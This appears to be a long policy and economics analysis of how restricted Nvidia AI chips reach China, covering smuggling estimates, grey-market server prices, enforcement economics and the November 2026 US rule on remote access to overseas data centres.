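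Epoch AI's export-side median of 530,000 is well below the 900,000 in the middle line because it discounts the largest cases separately. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged computing capacity. The simulation assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's catalogue in the Megaspeed case. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the alleged total to about 190,000 H100e, and the same calculation then gives about 610,000.

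Epoch AI's report gives the range for the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The medians are almost the same, so the choice of range hardly affects the central estimate. It does affect the low end of the estimate, since a 60 per cent rate gives about 376,000 H100e in the simplified calculation.

### A test from November 2026

A claim about one network offers a way to test these figures. The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reported that Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of chips reach Chinese companies. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard's *Nvidia CEO's affair with alleged spy*, the report cited two people who know her and said she had helped move about 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, with some A100s. Reuters could not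 verify the account.

The claim amounts to slightly less than 240,000 H100e, because each A100 counts as less than one H100e. Some of these chips may already be in Epoch AI's list, which includes 111,000 H100e for Megaspeed, the company Alice Huang once controlled. The claim therefore adds between about 130,000 H100e, if the network's chips include all of Megaspeed's, and almost 240,000, if they include none. The overlap is probably small, because Epoch AI believes most of the missing Megaspeed chips are Blackwells.

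Total allegations would therefore rise to between 410,000 and 520,000 H100e, or 330,000 to 420,000 after the discount for accuracy. Dividing these figures by the 25 per cent detection rate again would overstate the total. A newly exposed network was already part of the undetected trade, so exposing it raises the detection rate as well as the known total. The claim fits inside Epoch AI's range, but if it is true, the median of 660,000 would look low, because known cases would already make up half or more of it and dozens of smaller vendors would have to account for the rest.

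There are reasons to doubt the figure of 240,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* attributes $4.6 billion of the purchases to Megaspeed and $2 billion to its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Nvidia had located about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, so at most 50,000 had gone to China by then. The network would have had to buy the other 190,000 with the roughly $2.9 billion that Megaspeed itself didn't spend, at about $15,000 each. Lui allegedly paid more than twice as much per chip for servers with H100s. Either the network spent far more than $7.5 billion, or Megaspeed moved chips after Nvidia had counted them, or the figure is too high. The figure may also include chips that Chinese customers only rented in Southeast Asia.

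Chinese loan records confirm part of the story, but on a much smaller scale. Borrowers who pledge equipment as collateral register it in a database at China's central bank. New York Times reporters checked serial numbers from these filings against the server makers' websites. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports their finding that three Chinese companies connected to Huang and her family had acquired nearly 400 servers with restricted chips, including 28 with Blackwells. At eight chips a server, this comes to about 3,200 chips, little more than 1 per cent of the 240,000. The database leaves out equipment that nobody has borrowed against, so it can neither confirm nor rule out the larger figure.

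Reuters searched the same registry and found up to 764 servers and computing modules at linked companies, but The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) notes that the records do not establish that the equipment contained banned chips. For example, one entry lists 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 quadrillion operations per second, or about 966 trillion each. That is close to the H100's speed at 16-bit precision, but it also fits the versions of the chip with slower connections that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

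### Higher and lower figures

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into 1.5 million chips if all are B200s, which use up to 1,000 watts each, or 2.1 million if all are 700-watt H200s. SemiAnalysis did not publish the number of chips or explain how it measured the power. If its figure covers whole servers, including fans, memory and ordinary processors, it implies fewer chips. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range.

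Some large numbers in the press rest on weaker evidence. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, credits Epoch AI with an estimate of two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's April 2026 report gives a median of 466,000 and an upper bound of about 1.1 million. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites 276,000 chips for 2026, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute reached that number for a forecast by assuming that smugglers would take 4 per cent of the chips American companies planned to make.

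Nvidia gives the lowest figure. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion at less than half of one per cent "in recent court cases" and called it a drop in the bucket. Court cases leave out undetected smuggling. Nvidia is also comparing the diverted chips with the tens of millions of processors it says are in service in approved countries. Half a per cent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, which would be a large number in China. US officials believe that smugglers have already brought in more than 115,000, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

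Trade statistics offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on court cases or vendors' accounts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 analysis that found the data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia alone. At about $35,000 a chip, roughly what Lui allegedly paid, $3 billion would buy about 85,000 chips. Such data can show that more hardware entered a country than its known data centres hold, but not what happened to each machine.

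### A third of China's computing capacity

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but roughly a third of China's, because China has so little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Including them brings China's share to about 8 per cent.

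Epoch AI states that nearly 300,000 H100e would be a quarter of what China had bought legally or made by then, which implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e makes the smuggled share about 35 per cent. The share is 19 per cent at the low end of the smuggling range and 57 per cent at the high end, so smuggling could be anything from a useful supplement to China's main source of AI chips.

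CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was lower, with smuggled chips making up 10 per cent of the capacity China acquired that year for training models and 6 per cent of the capacity it acquired for running them. CNAS expected the share to rise in 2025 because the United States restricted the H20 in April that year.

The smuggled share is smaller if the total includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk counted about 2.7 million H100e in the spring of 2026, including estimated access to Western cloud services, and 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a quarter of that. Another ChinaTalk writer then tried to check the count without using chip sales. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* starts from what Chinese users do with AI, such as chatbots, video generation and surveillance, and estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100e for this and for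 training new models. It then assumes that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. This is strikingly close to the first count, but it depends heavily on the assumed rate. The article considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

### What Chinese laboratories train with

CNAS reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, counting only models whose developers disclosed their hardware. This shows how much Chinese laboratories depended on foreign chips, but it isn't evidence of smuggling. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the investment firm that owns the AI company DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022,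 before the controls began. Other laboratories used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

The evidence is stronger for recent models, because it has never been legal to send Blackwell chips to China without a licence. Training hardware can leave traces in a model's weights. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Fernholz reports that DePue found signs of Blackwell chips in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the total at six leading models from the four companies.

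These traces don't show where the chips were or whether the developers used them for the whole training run. The laboratories could have rented Blackwells abroad, which was lawful for much of this period. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand (The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026)). DePue's findings are therefore good evidence that the controls failed to keep the best chips from leading Chinese laboratories, but weaker evidence of smuggling.

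### Do the leaks defeat the controls?

CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" American efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. Smuggled chips are also better than those China can make in large numbers. Nvidia says Huawei's progress has removed the need to smuggle, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese-made chips tend to have more defects and that many developers share the supply, which makes large training runs harder.

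People who think the controls still work can accept all of this and still argue that smuggled chips arrive too late, cost too much and come in lots too small to change the balance. They compare China's position with what it would have been under free trade, when Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity and could sell as much as buyers could afford. All the chips smuggled through 2025 roughly equal what one American company, xAI, had at the time, and many Chinese companies, universities and agencies have to share them. Excluding smuggled chips, China's share of the world's capacity has been shrinking.

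The delay is short, about a year for Blackwell servers, but the extra cost is more significant. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, and the sellers in Shenzhen asked for more than that for the newest servers.

The claim that chips are smuggled in small lots fits the evidence from 2024 better than later evidence. In 2024, Chinese vendors described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as suitable for training the most advanced models. A few orders were already larger, including one for 2,400 H100s cited by CNAS. At 400 trillion operations per second each, those chips would reach the EU's compute threshold in about four months. By 2025, two alleged schemes accounted for most of the known smuggled computing capacity. Bloomberg reported that companies in western China were building dozens of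 data centres that could hold 115,000 restricted processors. The claim would not hold for a buyer who obtained enough smuggled servers to fill one of these data centres.

How well the controls have worked therefore depends on their purpose. They have failed to keep advanced chips out of China, and Chinese laboratories can train strong models on hardware that the US tried to deny them. They have done better at limiting the total number of chips, which determines how many large experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. That total also depends on legal sales. Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in the previous two years, although approved chips may never be delivered.

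Chinese buyers still seem to want far more chips than they can get. Some have converted gaming processors to run AI. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, applied to the US government for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. They asked for about 1.7 times the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The companies would have had little reason to apply if smugglers could have supplied that many chips.

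## What does smuggling cost, and can enforcement make it unprofitable?

Chinese buyers want more banned chips than smugglers deliver, so something limits the supply. Economists would look first at the smuggler's costs. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats crime as a choice people make when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. A government can therefore deter crime by making punishment more likely or more severe. But policing costs money, so a government that wants to keep society's total losses low will tolerate some crime, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

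Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, extended this reasoning to a whole market, with illegal drugs as the example. Arrests and seizures raise sellers' expected costs, competition passes those costs on in the price, and buyers buy less. The size of the drop depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. Estimates for drugs centre on about −0.5, so a 10 per cent price rise cuts consumption by only about 5 per cent. Buyers therefore spend more in total, and the extra money draws more resources into smuggling.

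### The break-even price

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for *w* and spends *t* on transport and brokers. Authorities seize a share *q* of shipments, so the smuggler can sell only the remaining 1 − *q*, at a price *P*. There is also a probability π of a penalty, which comes to *F* for each server. The smuggler breaks even when expected revenue equals expected cost:

(1 − q)P = w + t + πF

P = (w + t + πF) / (1 − q)

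Becker and colleagues use a single probability for both seizure and punishment. A model of chip smuggling needs two, because the authorities often achieve one without the other. Greg Lui was arrested about two years after most of his alleged sales, too late to intercept the servers. Agents can also seize a shipment whose owner lives outside their jurisdiction.

Lui allegedly paid about $280,000 for each server with eight H100s. Epoch AI considers resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price possible, which would put such a server at $420,000 to $560,000. A smuggler with no other costs would break even at the lower price if authorities seized a third of shipments, and at the higher price if they seized half.

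Other costs reduce the losses a smuggler can bear. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), mentions value-added tax of 13 per cent on ordinary imports from Hong Kong and a broker's fee of about $5,000 a server. Together these come to roughly $40,000 on a $280,000 server. Applied Materials' $252 million settlement is one guide to the penalty. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) puts the value of the equipment the company shipped at $126 million, so it paid twice the value of the goods. At the same ratio, the penalty would be $560,000 a server.

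| Smuggler's costs besides the server | Break-even seizure share, resale at $420,000 | Break-even seizure share, resale at $560,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 50% |
| $40,000 for tax and brokers | 24% | 43% |
| $40,000, and a 10% chance of the penalty | 10% | 33% |
| $40,000, and a 25% chance of the penalty | Loses money with no seizures | 18% |

A one-in-four chance of paying such a penalty would therefore end the trade at the lower price, even with no seizures. Actual penalties have been much smaller relative to the trade. Gerut reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for semiconductor technology smuggled to China in the year to May 2026. Most of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, a design software company that agreed to pay $95 million, and neither case concerned AI chips. Even if chip smugglers had paid the whole $420 million, they would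 have paid only about $1,500 for each of the 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, or $12,000 a server. That would lower the break-even seizure share at the $420,000 price from 33 to about 30 per cent. The comparison is rough because investigations take years, and penalties for smuggling in 2025 may still come.

Prison is harder to price. Lui could face more than 20 years if convicted on every count, according to NDTV Profit. But a sentence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of servers, and $300 million would buy more than 1,000 at the price he allegedly paid. If a smuggler would give up $20 million to avoid prison, even certain conviction would add only $20,000 to the cost of each of 1,000 servers. A larger operation can spread the punishment over more sales, though it is also easier to notice.

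Sellers' checks also limit smuggling by restricting how many servers smugglers can get. The three people accused of planning a route through Thailand allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and later tried to buy 500 more. Both deals failed, the first because of a company's compliance controls. A smuggler loses some time when an order is refused but the full purchase price when a shipment is seized, so refusals have little effect on the break-even price.

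### What Chinese buyers pay

The premium varied widely even in the early deals. Epoch AI lists one seller who bought chips for about $50 million and sold them for $103 million, and another who paid $180 million and received $230 million. In July 2025 a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan in China, about 50 per cent above the American price, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

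That investigation covered the three months after the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. Demand for the B200 jumped, and at least $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China. The market grew quieter once Nvidia announced that H20 licences were coming, which suggests that some buyers treat lawful and smuggled chips as substitutes. But Tom's Hardware gives only one price range for the period, which isn't enough to tell how much the premium changed. Epoch AI notes that China then restricted H20 imports itself, and that it is unclear whether gray-market sales recovered.

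Prices for the newer B300 server have risen much further. A Reuters report from April 2026, published in The Standard as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, put the price at 7 million yuan, up from about 4 million in late 2025. By June it was above 8 million, according to the Financial Times, cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Caijing found quotes above 17 million in Shenzhen on 10 October. Most recently, three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price was 22 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

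| Date | Chips in the server | Price in China | US price | Ratio | Break-even seizure share, no other costs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 8 B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About $280,000–330,000 | 1.5 | 33% | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | 8 B300 | About $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | 12% | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 8 B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | 45% | The Standard |
| June 2026 | 8 B300 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 | 64% | Thubron |
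| October 2026 | 8 B300 | About $2.5 million | $550,000 | 4.6 | 78% | Caijing |
| December 2026 | 8 B300 | $3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 | 60–74% | Freedom Bunker |

American prices vary almost as much as Chinese ones, partly because server makers charge different amounts, so small changes in the ratio between the two mean little. Most of the Chinese figures are also quotes rather than completed sales. But the price in China has risen about fivefold in a year, which is more than either problem can explain.

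Enforcement probably caused part of the rise. Four industry sources told Reuters that supply had dried up after the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026. But demand was also growing. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the world's token use, a measure of how much text AI models process, rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent in the year to March. Uncertainty over the H200 added to the pressure, because both governments had approved exports but no chips had shipped by April.

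How many fewer chips arrive when the price rises depends on how strongly buyers respond. Suppose enforcement caused the rise from $570,000 to $1 million per server and nothing else changed. If chip buyers respond as weakly as drug users, with an elasticity of −0.5, they buy about 24 per cent fewer servers but spend a third more in total, so smugglers' revenue grows. With an elasticity of −2, they buy two-thirds fewer and smugglers' revenue falls by over 40 per cent.

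There is no established estimate for AI chips, but buyers have alternatives. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips in April. Other buyers rent servers. Reuters found monthly rents of up to 190,000 yuan for a B300 server in China. At that rate, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan for the server would recover the price in about three years. However, renting out a smuggled server in China spreads its cost over several users and leaves the server in the country.

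### Delay, defaults and missing support

Buyers of diverted systems face costs beyond the purchase price, because Nvidia gives those systems no service or support. A company whose server fails cannot rely on Nvidia to replace it, though Tom's Hardware points out that enough chips are in use in China to suggest that buyers find help elsewhere.

Delivery is slow and uncertain. In August 2026, one dealer quoted Caijing a wait of 8 to 12 weeks for a B300 server, and authorities in a transit country might seize it. The seller might also default. A purchase contract from September set a penalty of 30 per cent if the seller passed the goods to somebody else. But if a seller has promised a server for 7 million yuan and the market price reaches 13 million before delivery, the seller can break the contract, pay a penalty of 2.1 million and receive an extra 6 million from a new buyer. Brokers told the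 magazine that many of the servers available for immediate sale came from such broken contracts.

Buyers can't easily choose how much to buy, either. One seller would sell a single server only if the customer also ordered eight for later delivery. A dealer who said his supply came through formal channels gave a minimum order of 128 servers, or 1,024 chips, which would cost about 1.3 billion yuan at September's contract price. Smaller buyers have to take what is available. A broker who visited three warehouses in Hong Kong counted at least four B300 servers, eight with H100s and more than a dozen with H200s. Each could run a chatbot, but a large training run works best on identical chips with fast connections between them, because in a mixed group the faster machines sit idle until the slower ones finish.

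Becker and colleagues count the lack of legal protection among the costs of an illegal trade. The chip trade has this problem even though resale within China is lawful, because the deals cross borders and pass through strangers. One group of buyers sent more than 8 million yuan for memory chips to a middleman in Hong Kong, who moved the money and fled abroad. In a deal for AMD servers, the brokers couldn't get their dollars out to the seller, and a trading company took over the sale and the commission.

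### Is smuggling a losing proposition?

Nvidia calls smuggling a losing proposition "legally, economically and technically". This is true for many people in the trade. Caijing followed a broker who went to Shenzhen in August 2026 and hadn't sold a single server two months later. One evening he waited outside a hotel with 40 or 50 other people who had heard that a B300 owner was staying there. Everyone he asked was a middleman, and the owner never appeared.

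The claim is much weaker for people with servers to sell. It was closest to being true in late 2025, when a B300 server cost only about 14 per cent more in China than in the United States and Chinese tax could have absorbed nearly all of the difference. At December 2026 prices, a smuggler who paid the American list price could lose more than half of their shipments and still cover the cost of the servers. CNAS estimates that three cases reported in 2024 probably earned smugglers about $140 million. An anonymous trader quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* claimed that people in the business were making around $15 million a month, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

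Enforcement can be effective even if the smugglers who avoid getting caught make high profits. Becker and colleagues show that the market price has to cover the losses of those who are caught, so those who escape earn more when penalties rise. The legal risk falls on the exporters and hardly at all on the resellers in Shenzhen.

### When one route closes

Enforcement on one route can push the trade onto another, which is called displacement. Suppose smugglers can deliver a server through Malaysia for $320,000 or through Japan for $350,000. If Malaysia closes its route completely and the Japanese route can carry all the traffic, the price rises by only $30,000. If the Japanese route can't carry it all, buyers bid against each other for the servers that still arrive, and smugglers in Japan make a large profit, which attracts others to look for a third route.

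Smugglers seem to have used Japan. A broker told Caijing that he had moved one B300 server from there to China in March 2026 and another in April, around the time of the Super Micro arrests. Taiwanese prosecutors also describe a company set up in Japan as a transit point. The dates show that an alternative route existed, though not that the arrests caused the trade to move there.

Renting chips abroad is an alternative to smuggling them, so restrictions on one affect the other. On 9 November 2026, Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, and put the black-market price of a B300 system at $2.8 million. BIS's rule on remote access followed within days. Sellers then offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, Stan reported in *US moves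 to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026). American rents for the chip fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, while rents in China rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November. In the formula, *w* falls and *P* rises, so a rule against renting has made smuggling the servers more profitable.

It is less certain that smugglers can take advantage of this. Nvidia has reportedly asked manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and one trader expected Chinese supply to run out within two or three months. In December a Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock. Closing several hubs at once leaves smugglers fewer alternatives, though second-hand chips already in the region are still available to anyone who can get them out.

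Displacement also affects whom the authorities should pursue. Becker and colleagues recommend concentrating on marginal suppliers, which are small and financially weak enough for extra costs to drive them out, because an efficient large supplier will absorb those costs. That advice suits fines better than arrests. If the traders who spoke to Reuters are right, prosecuting one alleged large supplier reduced the supply of chips more than many small seizures did, because nobody could quickly replace the lost volume.

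### Buyers who don't need a profit

All this assumes buyers care about price. A company that rents out chips or sells a chatbot has to earn back what it pays, but a military laboratory doesn't. C4ADS found defence-linked institutes buying restricted chips. If one of them needs a single server, a price of $3 million instead of $550,000 is unlikely to stop it.

The premium matters more for a state that wants to train a frontier model. A cluster of 10,000 B300s takes 1,250 servers, which would cost about $3.75 billion at the Shenzhen price and $690 million at $550,000 each. A government could afford the difference, or it could organise the smuggling itself and accept losses that would ruin a private smuggler. If authorities seized half its shipments, it would have to buy 2,500 servers to receive 1,250, which would cost about $1.4 billion before transport and bribes. That is still well below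 $3.75 billion, so the harder problem would be finding sellers for 2,500 servers without anyone noticing.

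## Can restricted companies rent computing power abroad instead?

A company can train a model on chips it rents for a few months. A developer in Hangzhou, for example, could rent capacity at a data centre in Malaysia. Its engineers would log in remotely, upload the training data and code, start the run, and download the weights when training ends. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and can be downloaded over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under five hours. To offer the model to customers, the developer can leave a copy in Malaysia and send users' questions there. Because the chips stay in Malaysia, the developer doesn't have to smuggle them into China.

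### Why renting seemed lawful

US export law developed around shipments. BIS earlier advised that computing services fell outside its regulations because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies had based their compliance work on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

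In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which required a licence for advanced chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly state whether chips were also "for" a company that only rented time on them.

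For a while it was unclear whether this requirement still existed. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked the agency how much of the requirement remained (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS told bona fide data centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

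Many in Washington also thought the law had a gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended export controls to remote access, but it had not become law when BIS acted in November.

### How much capacity Chinese companies rented

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in these years, and the National Law Review connects their rise to data centres built to serve China. Import figures can't show how much of this capacity Chinese companies rented, because the same countries also host Western customers and supply smugglers.

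Individual deals could be very large. Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent, the Chinese technology group, covered about 100,000 chips. Their combined computing capacity would equal about 15 per cent of all the capacity that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025 if they were H100s, or about a third if they were B200s.

Restricted companies plausibly rent several hundred thousand H100e in total, but this is a rough guess from comparing two counts. ChinaTalk's count, which includes access to Western cloud services, is about 800,000 H100e higher than the sum of Epoch AI's figures for legal, domestic and smuggled chips. The counts differ in date and method, so the difference between them isn't a measure of how much these companies rent.

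Nvidia reportedly required at least 51 per cent of a partner's new business to come from non-Chinese customers. This was a loose limit, since a partner adding 20,000 chips could still rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies.

### The November 2026 rule

The limit has been far lower since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that the sender knows provides, or will provide, "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case, so some Chinese customers may still get large amounts of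 computing power legally.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips to which these companies have access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold. The National Law Review puts the limit for newer chips at 333 B200s or 222 B300s. A developer with 757 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need a little over a year to reach the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

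An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several of its sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

The rule also covers chips that arrived before anyone planned to rent them to a Chinese company. Export law applies to transfers within a foreign country, and BIS treats a change to a restricted use as such a transfer even if the chip doesn't move. A Malaysian operator that has served only local customers must therefore get a licence before it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Sellers have to warn buyers of this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

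Enforcement depends mainly on customer checks. A company selling servers to a data centre must find out how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Since November, a seller can no longer plead ignorance of its customer's customers.

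Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a user sees, are exempt. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the exemption applies only if the computing power is used exclusively for such systems and someone files an online report about it.

Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

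The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which the National Law Review says it must do monthly. An American cloud company can therefore put advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre without a country licence, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to it. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. The Commerce Department can add more countries.

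The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, as Huawei's front companies did to get dies from TSMC. Factories and packaging plants now have fewer ways to show that an unfamiliar designer's chip needs no licence.

### The dispute over "for an entity"

In the preamble's most contentious passage, BIS maintains that the 2023 requirement "has never been limited" to chips delivered to a Chinese company. According to BIS, a chip was also "for" such a company if the company bought it indirectly or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. On this reading, anyone who has already sent chips to such a data centre without a licence broke the law, and BIS advises companies to report their own violations.

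BIS has a reasonable argument from the text. "For" is a broader word than "to", and if an operator orders 10,000 chips because a Chinese tenant has already agreed to rent all of them, most people would say the chips are for the tenant. A rule that stopped the tenant from buying those chips but let the operator buy them on the tenant's behalf would also have made little sense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made claims about earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable", and the history counts against them. The claims conflict with the agency's own advice on computing services. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, from which WilmerHale infer that it apparently thought it needed new powers from Congress. The agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales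 to China in January, called for customer checks against unauthorised remote access, so BIS could address the subject explicitly when it wanted to. The words "for an entity" also don't suggest a 50 per cent threshold.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI, under an executive order.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A company accused of an old violation could also point out that BIS, which gave the original advice, didn't write the rule that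 contradicts it.

BIS's position is strongest where a Chinese customer commissioned the data centre, or signed a contract for most of its capacity, before the seller shipped the chips. It is much weaker where an operator bought chips for general use and found a Chinese tenant a year later, because the seller couldn't have known. A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a company that reports itself gives BIS evidence of conduct that may have been legal, but it risks a heavier penalty if it keeps quiet and BIS turns out to be right.

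The old requirement also matters for new deals because it has no minimum size. If a Chinese company rents 400 of the 500 H100s in a data centre, the rental is well below 12 million TPP, but BIS would regard the company as the primary user. To rent 757 H100s without crossing the 50 per cent threshold, it needs a data centre with at least 1,514.

### What the remaining gaps would yield

The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer. A Chinese company could therefore rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, or 7,570 in total. This would work well for trying out many small models at once or for running a finished model, since each site can answer users' questions by itself. It would work badly for one large training run, because the machines must constantly exchange results and long distances slow that exchange. If the company wrote software to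 pool the ten sites, it would arguably turn them into linked data centres, though the operators and their suppliers might not find out.

A restricted company could get much more computing power by hiding its ownership. A front company in Singapore can sign a lease as easily as it can order servers, and the restricted company behind it gets all the computing power leased. BIS wants the checks to cover ownership so that companies can't escape the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". But the seller relies on the data centre's checks, and the data centre may rely on documents from the tenant, so one good forgery can deceive both. The data centre has an advantage over a server maker in spotting a front company, because it deals with its customer every day and can notice who pays the bills and where people log in from.

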